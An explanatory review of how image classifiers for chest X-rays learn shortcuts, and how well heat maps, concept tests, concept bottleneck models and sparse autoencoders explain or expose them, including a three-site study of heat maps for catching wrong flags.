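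The result is now mostly of historical interest, and it is no longer accurate to say that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. A much larger network that Google researchers described in 2023 classified by shape 87% of the time. Burgert and colleagues, who in 2025 suppressed cues one at a time instead of setting them against each other, concluded that even the older designs depended mainly on small-scale shapes. But a network could match people on the shape-or-texture test and still use the lettering on an X-ray, because the test doesn't measure reliance on cues that its designers left out.

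### Shortcuts that survive testing

Suppose every positive X-ray in a test set has a certain letter in the corner and no negative one does. A classifier that detects the letter and one that detects the disease will give the same answer on every image. Their sensitivity and specificity will be identical, because these depend only on the answers and the labels, and testing on more images of the same kind will not distinguish them.

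Even an imperfect link between the machine and the illness can make a classifier look accurate. Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and uses its portable machine for 90 of the ill patients and 45 of the 900 others. A classifier that merely recognises the portable machine has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. At another hospital, which uses the portable machine for half of all patients whether or not they are ill, both figures fall to 50%.

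Testing at an outside hospital therefore exposes a shortcut only if the cue and the disease are linked differently there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam at new hospitals as well as the original one. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both places, recognising men could raise a network's score at both. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the score at the other hospitals came from shortcuts. Relying on the direction of the beam would probably have lowered the score there, since the American collection had the opposite imbalance, with the front-to-back view making up 26% of the repository that supplied the positive cases and 40% of the negatives.

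Some shortcuts are also hard to see. Zhang, Griner and colleagues showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) that a network can use an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, as cues for COVID-19. Cropping out the letters would not remove these cues, and they would be hard to pinpoint with a heat map because sharpness is a property of the whole image.

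The most direct test is to collect cases in which only the cue or only the disease is present, such as patients with chest drains and no pneumothorax. But somebody has to think of the cue first. Even unreliable explanations can help a tester find possible cues, which the tester then checks by editing images or collecting new ones.

### Should people have to understand the classifier?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions developers should build models that people can interpret, instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

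Rudin's example for images is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, called prototypes. One prototype might be the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and another its throat. The network measures how similar the best-matching part of the new photograph is to each prototype, then adds up the similarities for each species:

score for a species = Σ_j (weight of prototype j × similarity to prototype j).

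The user sees the matched parts and their weights, which determine the label. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. She expects accurate interpretable models to exist in many other fields, reasoning that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is probably interpretable.

Rudin's case for interpretable models is much stronger for tables of data than for images. Most of her examples concern re-arrest, credit or power grid failures, where inputs such as age and debt already mean something to people. She acknowledges that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability. A prototype network can show that a patch of one X-ray resembles a patch of another, but not how they are alike. They might contain the same kind of haze, or the same machine might have blurred both.

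Rudin can reply that seeing the matched patches is still a large improvement. A radiologist who saw that the network had matched two letters would know at once that something was wrong. Rudin's policy proposal is also fairly modest, since it would forbid an opaque model only where an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would only require the seller to report how well interpretable methods perform. This seems a reasonable requirement, though it offers no guidance where the interpretable methods do worse.

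*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* questions Rudin's dismissal of approximate explanations. It argues that they can still help clinicians who work with a classifier make more accurate decisions and justify them. This needs to be tested in experiments with clinicians, since an explanation that is right 90% of the time might help or hurt depending on how people use it.

Others ask for proof that a classifier works without insisting on knowing how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also done a lot of harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Doctors can't fully explain their own judgements either. On this view,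 choosing a less accurate classifier because people can interpret it means missing more diagnoses.

Defenders of interpretable models and defenders of testing can both cite a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia using medical records. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma. Defenders of testing reply that the network's prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that using it to decide who needs that care would have been a mistake because nobody had tested it for that task. That is a fair point, but looking inside an interpretable model let people notice and correct such a problem before anyone was harmed.

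The most serious problem for the testing camp is that a test supports conclusions only about conditions like those tested. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, but scanners, image-processing software and the mix of patients vary. A good drug trial also assigns treatment at random, so the benefit cannot be due to an unnoticed difference between the groups. A classifier's test score can be due to such a difference, as the COVID-19 networks show. A high average score can also hide rare but very serious errors.

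Supporters of testing answer that classifiers should be treated more like drugs. Regulators would approve each one for specific uses, and hospitals would compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes. They would test it at varied sites and repeat the checks as conditions change. This would catch many shortcuts, but it is expensive, and it is unclear how much of the evidence would still apply after a hospital buys a new scanner. The Thai system, for example, missed more cases at new hospitals.

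Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but denies that test accuracy alone is enough. Networks with equal test scores can behave very differently in use, and unusual cases may be more common than a test set suggests. Rudin starts from nearly the same fact, that many models fit the data equally well. She sees it as a reason to hope that one of them is interpretable, which is compatible with Duede's doubt that a model with a good score is reliable.

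Duede also rejects the comparison between networks and scientific instruments. Seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on telescopes without understanding optics, because a physical process connected the star to the image and behaved consistently within limits they could establish. The detector in an X-ray machine is also this kind of instrument, since radiation causes the brightness values. But the step from brightness values to a label depends on a formula that training happened to produce. People trust computer simulations because they know the principles behind the calculation, and they expect human experts to have good reasons for their claims. A network fits none of these cases, so Duede thinks relying on one requires a new kind of justification, which explanation methods might help provide.

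Astronomers found the limits of their telescopes by experiment. This is harder to do with a trained network, even though it always gives the same score for the same image, because developers may not know which conditions to vary. A thermometer has only a few to check. For the COVID-19 networks, the conditions that mattered included lettering, shoulder position and probably sharpness, and the developers had no such list in advance. This argument is convincing for a new classifier but weaker for one that has worked for years at many different hospitals.

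Scorzato goes further than Duede in holding that interpretability is a precondition for assessing the reliability of any model. That seems too strong, because DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks were unreliable through ordinary testing at another hospital. But they needed heat maps, redrawn images and hand editing to find out why, and without that knowledge it would have been hard to say what data to collect next.

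How much opacity matters also depends on whether someone can check the label independently. Duede grants that opacity is irrelevant where people can verify the output by other means. Blackman, reviewing the medical debate, advises against opaque systems that act on their own but finds the case against other unexplained systems much less compelling. A radiologist with time to look at the X-ray is far better able to check the label than a driver who gets an alert just before a crash. But the radiologist's check protects the patient only if it catches the errors, and seeing the image does not guarantee that.

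## Heat maps and what they show about a decision

Chest X-ray software often shows a heat map beside each flag so that a radiologist can see whether the network responded to the lungs or to something irrelevant. The map can help catch wrong flags only if it shows what drove the score and looks different for wrong flags than for correct ones. Some methods pass basic tests of faithfulness, but a November 2026 study of three hospital sites found that the maps for wrong flags were usually about as sensible as those for correct flags.

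### Gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made heat maps with the same calculus that trains a network. They kept the weights fixed and computed how a small change in each pixel would affect the score for a category. Close to a given image I₀, the score S is approximately a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

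The list w, called the gradient, has one number for each pixel of a black-and-white image. The map shows the size of each number but not its sign.

A pixel is bright on this map if changing it slightly would change the score a lot, but a bright pixel didn't necessarily contribute much to the score. Suppose a lung contains so much haze that the score has levelled off. Slightly less haze wouldn't change the score, so the map can be dark there, even though removing all the haze would eliminate the flag.

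### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which works from the last layers of a network instead of from the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which use the same pattern detectors at every position in the image. By the last layers, such a network has reduced the image to a stack of coarse grids, each recording how strongly one feature is present at each position. Many designs, including the common 121-layer one, then average each grid to a single number, multiply that number by a weight for the category, and add up the results:

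S = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/N) Σ_{x,y} f_k(x, y).

Here f_k(x, y) is the strength of feature k at position (x, y), w_k is the feature's weight, N is the number of positions and b is a constant. The class activation map applies the same weights at each position separately:

M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y).

An invented network for pneumonia, for example, has two-by-two grids and two features. "Haze" has a weight of 3, "clear lung" has a weight of −1, and b is 0.

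| Position | Haze | Clear lung | Map value (3 × haze − clear lung) |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper left | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| upper right | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| lower left | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| lower right | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| average | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The network averages each grid and then applies the weights, so the score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2. The map applies the weights first, and its average is also 2. The order makes no difference to the total, so in every network of this design

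average of M = S − b.

The heat map divides the classifier's score among the parts of the image, so it cannot be independent evidence that the score is right. If the score is high, the map must have high values somewhere, even when the flag is wrong.

A heat map can reveal that a score depends on evidence that shouldn't count, because the map shows where the evidence is and the score doesn't. If the haze value of 3 had been in the upper left instead of the lower right, the score would still be 2, but the map would peak in a different place. Experiments are needed to determine whether knowing the location helps anyone catch errors.

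### Grad-CAM

CAM works only on networks that average their final grids. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended it to other convolutional networks by using gradients in place of the weights. They measure how much the score would change with each value in grid k, and average the results over the grid:

a_k = (1/N) Σ_{x,y} ∂S/∂f_k(x, y).

The map is then

L(x, y) = max(0, Σ_k a_k f_k(x, y)).

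In a network that averages its final grids, the gradient is w_k/N at every position. Grad-CAM then gives the class activation map divided by N, with the negative values set to zero. In the example, the four values become 0, 0.75, 0 and 2.25.

Setting negative values to zero removes the evidence against the label from the map. A radiologist looking at this map would see the haze on the right but would not see that the clear lung on the left had lowered the score. Software also often stretches the values to fill the colour scale, so a map with values a tenth as large can look identical.

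The maps are also coarse. In one network in the 2026 study, the final grids were 10 by 10 for a 320 by 320 pixel image, so each value covered a square 32 pixels wide. Blurring these squares together produces the smooth blobs in the overlay. Each value can also depend on pixels well outside its own square, because every layer combines information from neighbouring positions.

### LIME and SHAP

Other methods alter the image and watch how the output changes, so they need no access to the network's insides. The best known is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and makes many copies of the image with random patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy, then gives each patch a weight so that adding up the weights of the visible patches approximately reproduces the scores.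 Formally, it chooses the weights that minimise

Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the classifier's score for copy z, g(z) is the sum of the weights of the visible patches, and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The method keeps only a small number of patches, and the heat map highlights those with large positive weights.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) points out that LIME fits its weights to the list of patches, not to the image itself, so the way the software divides the image limits what the explanation can pick out. If a lead marker and part of a lung fall in the same patch, LIME cannot separate them. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that if a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no set of patches can explain the label.

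SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, divides the credit using a formula from game theory called the Shapley value. Suppose a network's estimate of pneumonia is 10% with both the haze and a side-marking letter hidden, 40% with only the haze visible, 50% with only the letter visible, and 90% with both visible. Revealing the haze adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 35. The letter adds 40 or 50, so its credit is 45. Together they account for the full rise of 80 points. With M regions, the credit for region i is

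φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other regions, |S| is the number of regions in the set, and f is the output when only the listed regions are visible.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way to divide the credit so that it always adds up to the output and meets two other reasonable conditions. One is that a region's credit must not fall if a change to the model makes the region matter more. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee this. Even 20 regions have over a million combinations, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations.

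The Shapley values add up to the output minus a baseline, so SHAP also breaks the output down without checking it. To hide part of an image, the software has to fill the gap with something, such as grey, an average of nearby pixels, or material from other images. An X-ray with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to the hole.

Most of these maps also don't show why the classifier chose one class over another. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish this question, "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", from the narrower "Why husky?", which the maps do address. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch of haze usually wants to know why the software chose pneumonia over fluid, and the same patch might support either. In a network that averages its final grids, subtracting the fluid map from the pneumonia map would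 show where the evidence for the two differs.

### Do the maps depend on the network?

Some popular heat maps barely depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random.

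Guided backpropagation produces heat maps that are crisp, attractive outlines of the object in the picture. A simple edge detector, which uses no network or training data, produces very similar images. People had been judging the maps partly by whether they looked right, but an outline of a bird looks right regardless of how the network reached its decision.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. Another method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, which helps when the score has levelled off, and then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. When the researchers randomised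 the weights, the pattern of positive and negative values soon lost any relation to the original map, but a person could still make out the bird because the multiplication leaves traces of the image in the map.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, showing that the results of the randomisation test depend on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, even a random network may produce a map of that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers combined two objects in one image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a network to classify only one of them. The trained network's maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network, and guided backpropagation passed the test. The 2018 result is therefore a weaker reason to reject guided backpropagation than it first appeared,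 though the warning against judging maps by eye still holds.

Heat maps for medical images had similar problems. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2020) report that five of eight methods failed the weight-randomisation test on one dataset and two failed it on another. Every method failed at least one of the study's criteria, which also included repeatability.

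*CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* treats the randomisation test as a minimum requirement, which seems right, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what they do. A more demanding test is to hide parts of the image and check whether the score falls most where the map is brightest. When Selvaraju and colleagues did this on 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean the same ordering of patches and 0 no relation. The result supports their claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than its rivals, but 0.25 is a weak correlation. Some of the mismatch may come from the test itself, since hiding a patch puts something artificial in its place.

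### Comparing the maps with radiologists' markings

Another common test compares the map with the area that an expert marks. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, found that the gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* compared three networks built to detect signs of drowning on CT scans of the dead. The median overlap between the maps and human markings, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.48, 0.34 and 0.14. The lowest-scoring network's maps covered everything the people had marked, as well as a large area they had not.

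A heat map may match an expert's outline poorly because it misrepresents the network, or because it correctly shows that the network relies on something the expert would ignore. For example, a faithful map of a network that detects lettering would score zero against a radiologist's outline of the lungs. These comparisons therefore measure how plausible the map is to an expert, not how faithful it is to the network. For a radiologist deciding whether to accept a flag, the cause of a poor match may matter less than whether it suggests that the label is wrong.

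### Three sites and 303,768 decisions

Chapagai and colleagues tested this directly. They used a 121-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides the image into small squares and learns how to combine information across them. Both had been trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers ran them on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi that they counted as one site. Each network decided whether to flag up to 12 findings per image, for a total of 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and site, so there were many errors to detect.

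To judge thousands of maps without a person looking at each one, the researchers defined a score called anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the map's total that lies in the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers).

If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the map's total, E is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image gives 1, and one concentrated in the corners gives less than 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image accounts for differences in how hospitals frame their X-rays.

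The maps were much worse than radiologists at locating findings. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the area 88.8% of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it includes findings the networks missed. On a larger set of findings at Stanford, the convolutional network's rate was 54.1% overall and 68.7% for the findings it had flagged.

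For error detection, the researchers again used AUROC, now to measure how well correct flags were ranked above wrong ones. They first combined two signals that don't involve a heat map: how far the network's output was from the threshold, and whether the output stayed the same when the image was mirrored. They set the weights using NIH patients, as a developer would before selling the software to other hospitals. Then they added enrichment and measured the change in AUROC.

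| Network and site | Enrichment alone | Other signals | Other signals plus enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

The largest gain in the table is about 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site. Both networks passed the weight-randomisation test, so the maps had some connection to the networks, and a lack of one doesn't explain their failure. LIME and SHAP maps, tested on smaller samples, were also poor at separating correct flags from wrong ones, so the problem wasn't limited to Grad-CAM.

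In Hanoi, adding enrichment clearly worsened error detection for the convolutional network. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong once the other signals were taken into account, so the combination learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right, so the rule learned at the NIH was wrong there. Refitting the weights on Hanoi's own labels removed the harm but gave no reliable gain.

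The reversal probably comes more from the mix of cases than from a change in how the network processed X-rays. Some findings produce more concentrated maps than others, and the two sites differed in which findings the network flagged and how often it was wrong about each. Within a single finding, enrichment was close to what guessing would give at both sites. This explanation is of little help to a hospital, which doesn't know its mix of errors in advance.

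Chapagai and colleagues suggest that wrong flags have reasonable maps because a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles the disease, so the map highlights the chest just as it would for a real case. For the convolutional network, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of flags scored below 1. A map that highlights a corner of the image may still be a good reason to doubt a flag, but few flags had such a map.

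The most serious failure in the study left almost no flagged cases for a heat map to explain. With the same threshold, the convolutional network flagged 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lung tissue) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, or about one of 121 patients. The network still ranked the Stanford patients reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but nearly all of their scores fell below the threshold. A radiologist who checked the heat map for every flagged case would have learned nothing about the other 120 patients with edema. The remedy is to set the threshold again using local cases.

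An important weakness of the study as evidence against heat maps in general is that enrichment only measures whether the map concentrates on the chest. A map that highlights the wrong lung can therefore score as well as one that highlights the correct lung. A radiologist would notice the difference, but the study did not have radiologists read the maps. The NIH labels also came from written reports, so some of the flags counted as wrong were probably right. In the one positive result, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings at Stanford by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer when the researchers set the weights using local labels. Still, anyone selling heat maps as a way to catch wrong flags now needs evidence that they do, and a sensible-looking map should not make a radiologist more willing to accept a flag.

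### Finding shortcuts during development

Heat maps have worked better when developers use them to look for shortcuts. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network was responding to faces and hairstyles, so the researchers checked the training images. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor images and women in 93% of the nurse images. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses without changing the number of images, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test.

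Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME maps, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. The same students answered twice about the same images, so some may have noticed the snow by looking again. The snow was also more obvious than most shortcuts that classifiers learn in practice.

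Heat maps can help developers find shortcuts, even though they don't help with single decisions, because a shortcut affects many images. A developer who sees the same corner light up in hundreds of maps can be fairly sure that it isn't an accident. The developer can also test the idea, as the doctor-and-nurse team did by changing the training data and DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping letters between X-rays. If the maps were misleading, the developer has lost only a little time. A radiologist with one patient and one map can't run such a test and may act on a mistake.

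The developer still has to choose which maps to look at. Ribeiro and colleagues devised a procedure that selects a small set of examples covering as many of the important cues as possible, but it relies on recognising the same cue in different examples. Words are easy to match across documents, but a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, and they left that problem for later work. Because some cues, such as sharpness, have no location, a network may still rely on shortcuts even if none appear in the maps.

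An auditor might also track the maps after a system goes into service. For the convolutional network, maps for five of six findings became less concentrated on the chest at Stanford, and none became more concentrated. A monitor could have noticed the change. But for the transformer, the maps became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that a shift alone doesn't show whether decisions have become less reliable.

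### Showing a reader where to look

A heat map can also save a radiologist time by pointing to a finding, even if it can't confirm the label. Its accuracy depends on the finding. At the NIH, the brightest point of the convolutional network's map fell in the right place for 96.4% of enlarged hearts, but a radiologist doesn't need help finding the heart. For pleural thickening, a subtle change in the lining of the lungs, the rate in Hanoi was 5.3%. Saporta and colleagues also found that the maps do worst on small and irregular findings. These are the findings where a reader would benefit most from a pointer.

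To locate a finding, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to draw a box or an outline around it. Such networks outperformed all eight heat map methods in their study. Results were similar on everyday photographs. Zhou and colleagues' best system, trained without boxes, failed to name and locate the object in 37.1% of test images, even with five guesses. A network of the same basic design trained with boxes failed in 26.7%. *MedicalPatchNet* instead classifies patches of a chest X-ray, so the map comes directly from the network's calculation.

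Heat maps are a reasonable fallback for large findings when no network that draws boxes is available. Their main advantage is that the training data takes less work to prepare. The classifier needs only a label for each image, while a network that draws boxes usually needs experts to mark the location of thousands of findings by hand.

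## Explanations in terms of concepts and internal features

When a classifier flags a pneumothorax, a heat map may highlight the spot where a chest drain enters a pocket of air. The map shows where the classifier found its evidence, but not whether that evidence was the drain or the air. Other methods try to identify the evidence in terms people already use, such as "drain" or "stripes". So far these methods have helped developers and auditors more than readers checking a single flag. Tests published in 2026 also suggest that the names people give to a network's features are often only roughly right.

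### Testing a network for a concept

Suppose an auditor suspects that a pneumothorax classifier relies on drains. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test for this that doesn't require retraining. The auditor collects some X-rays that show a drain and a random set of other X-rays, runs them all through the network, and records the activity of the units in one layer. The activities for each image define a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A simple classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the drain images from the rest. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the drain side.

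Next, the auditor takes X-rays labeled as pneumothorax and computes how each one's score would respond if the layer's activity moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the layer's activity for image x, h computes the pneumothorax score from that activity, ∇h is the gradient of h, and v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. In an invented layer with three units, let the gradient be (2, −1, 0.5) and v be (0.6, 0, 0.8). Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6. This is positive, so more "drain" would raise the score for this X-ray. The result of the test is the share of pneumothorax X-rays for which S is positive. If that is 90 out of 100, the concept scores 0.9.

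Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison, and discard the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of a standard network, dots seemed to matter for recognising zebras, but they failed this check, while stripes passed it.

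To check the method against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers that had a word printed at the bottom. The word always named the object in the images used to train one network, and was unreliable to varying degrees in the images used to train the other three. Testing the networks on photographs without words showed how much each relied on the picture. The concept scores closely matched these results. Both methods indicated, for example, that all four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognize taxis.

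The researchers also showed heat maps from two of these networks to 50 online workers and asked how important the picture and the word were to the network. The workers correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong. This is further evidence against judging heat maps by eye. The workers didn't see concept scores, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have done better with them.

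Concept scores also helped explain the errors of a classifier that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The classifier often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). A kind of aneurysm more common at level 2 had high scores for level 1. A doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give this aneurysm less weight. The method only diagnoses the problem, so fixing it would take other tools.

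The main weakness of the method is that the vector captures whatever distinguishes the example images, which may not be the concept the auditor intended. Patients with chest drains are usually sicker than other patients, and radiographers may X-ray more of them with a portable machine, so a "drain" vector could partly represent the machine. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits. An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing drain X-rays with X-rays of equally ill patients who have no drain.

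The score also ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the classifier's score for every input by a trivial amount gets a perfect 1. The auditor still has to think of the concept, although testing it takes little effort. For one category, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.

### Building the concepts in

A concept bottleneck model predicts a value for each concept on a fixed list and then computes the label from those values alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied this design to photographs of 200 bird species and to 36,369 knee X-rays, and the models were competitive with ordinary networks in accuracy. For the X-rays, the label is a four-level grade of osteoarthritis, and the concepts are signs doctors use to assign it.

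The advantage for a reader is that a person can correct a concept and see the label change. In this simplified, invented example, a model rates three signs from 0 to 3 and computes

severity = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs + 0.2 × hardening,

then rounds the result to the nearest grade. Narrowing means that the gap between the bones has shrunk, spurs are bony growths at the joint's edge, and hardening is unusually dense bone.

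| | Narrowing | Spurs | Hardening | Severity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's values | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

The radiologist sees that the patient's knee was bent, which made the gap look narrower than it is, and changes the first value from 3 to 1. The grade falls from 2 to 1 without any retraining. With an ordinary classifier, the radiologist could only have accepted or rejected the grade.

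Concept bottleneck models go further than the prototype networks that Rudin recommends, which show that two image patches are alike but not in what respect. A concept bottleneck model reports a concept such as "severe narrowing", which a radiologist can check with a ruler. However, an ordinary opaque network still computes the concept values from the image. Someone also has to label the concepts in the training images, and radiologists can disagree about a sign such as narrowing just as they do about atelectasis. If the list of concepts omits a sign that matters, the model has to work without it or include it in some other way.

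### How information leaks through the concepts

The other route is the concept values themselves. Developers often train both parts of the model together by minimising

total error = label error + λ × concept error,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. If λ is small, the network can distort the concept values slightly to make the label more accurate.

Suppose a model decides whether to refer a patient, and one of its concepts is whether a spur is present, scored from 0 to 1. Neither of two patients has a spur. The model gives the first a score of 0.02 and the second 0.10, because the second patient's X-ray has a letter in the corner used only by a specialist clinic with many severe cases. If the model then multiplies this score by 20 and refers anyone whose total exceeds 1, the first patient gets 0.4 and is not referred, while the second gets 2.0 and is. The screen shows "spur: absent"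 for both patients, so the displayed concepts don't reveal that the letter changed the decision.

Training does little to discourage this. With the logarithmic error formula that most classifiers use, outputting 0.10 instead of 0.02 for an absent spur adds about 0.085 to the concept error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which studied the same knee and bird tasks, used a λ of 0.01 for birds. This makes the penalty less than 0.001, so even a tiny reduction in label error would outweigh it. The knee models used a λ of 1, and the researchers acknowledge that their results depend heavily on this choice.

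Leaked information also makes corrections unpredictable. If the radiologist confirms that there is no spur and the software sets the value to exactly 0, the software drops the referral, even though the radiologist only agreed with what the screen already showed. Rounding every value to a whole number before computing the label would prevent this particular leak but might reduce accuracy.

The bird data has another problem, which rounding doesn't fix. Every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the bird's breast or wings are hidden. A network can therefore get all 112 concepts right by recognising the species from anything in the picture, including the habitat, and then outputting that species' usual attributes. If it does this, the output "red wings" is no evidence that it used the wings in the picture. Each knee X-ray has its own concept labels, which makes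 this shortcut harder.

### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors and bottleneck models can find only concepts that somebody has listed, whereas a sparse autoencoder is used to search for patterns without a list. It is a small second network trained on the classifier's internal activity to separate features that share the same units.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a network that identifies 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The procedure begins with an activation vector, which is the list of unit activities at one position in one layer. In the layer that Sharma chose, each photograph has a 7 by 7 grid of positions with 768 numbers at each, so it supplies 49 vectors. The autoencoder converts each vector x into a code z of 8,192 numbers:

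z = max(0, W_e x + b_e).

Researchers call such a code overcomplete because it has more numbers than the vector it describes. A second step tries to rebuild the original vector from the code:

x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

Each number in the code has its own column in W_d, which is a direction in the space of unit activities. The reconstruction is a sum of these directions, weighted by the code. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

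L = mean (x − x̂)² + λ × mean |z|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most of the 8,192 numbers towards zero, so that a few directions account for each vector. Sharma set λ to 0.01. Other designs leave out this penalty and keep only the *K* largest numbers in the code. Each number in the code is a candidate feature that ideally represents one recognisable thing.

In the earlier invented example of four units storing six patterns, a chest drain alone produces the activity (1, 1, 0, 0), which a good autoencoder would turn into a six-number code with a 1 for the drain and zeros elsewhere. But a drain with a metal clip produces the same activity as a pacemaker with a rib fracture. Both explanations rebuild that vector perfectly with two active features, so the formula does not favor the true one.

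### Giving a feature a name

Training gives each feature a number, such as 3822, but no name. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the images or patches that activate it most and describing what they have in common. The 50 patches that most activate Sharma's feature 3822 mostly show the struts between a biplane's wings. Feature 2545 mostly responds to rear landing gear, but sometimes to engines, and its top 50 patches all come from images of Boeing 737s, so it could reasonably be named either "landing gear" or "something about a 737". Sharma studied eight features closely, and none responded to just one aircraft part.

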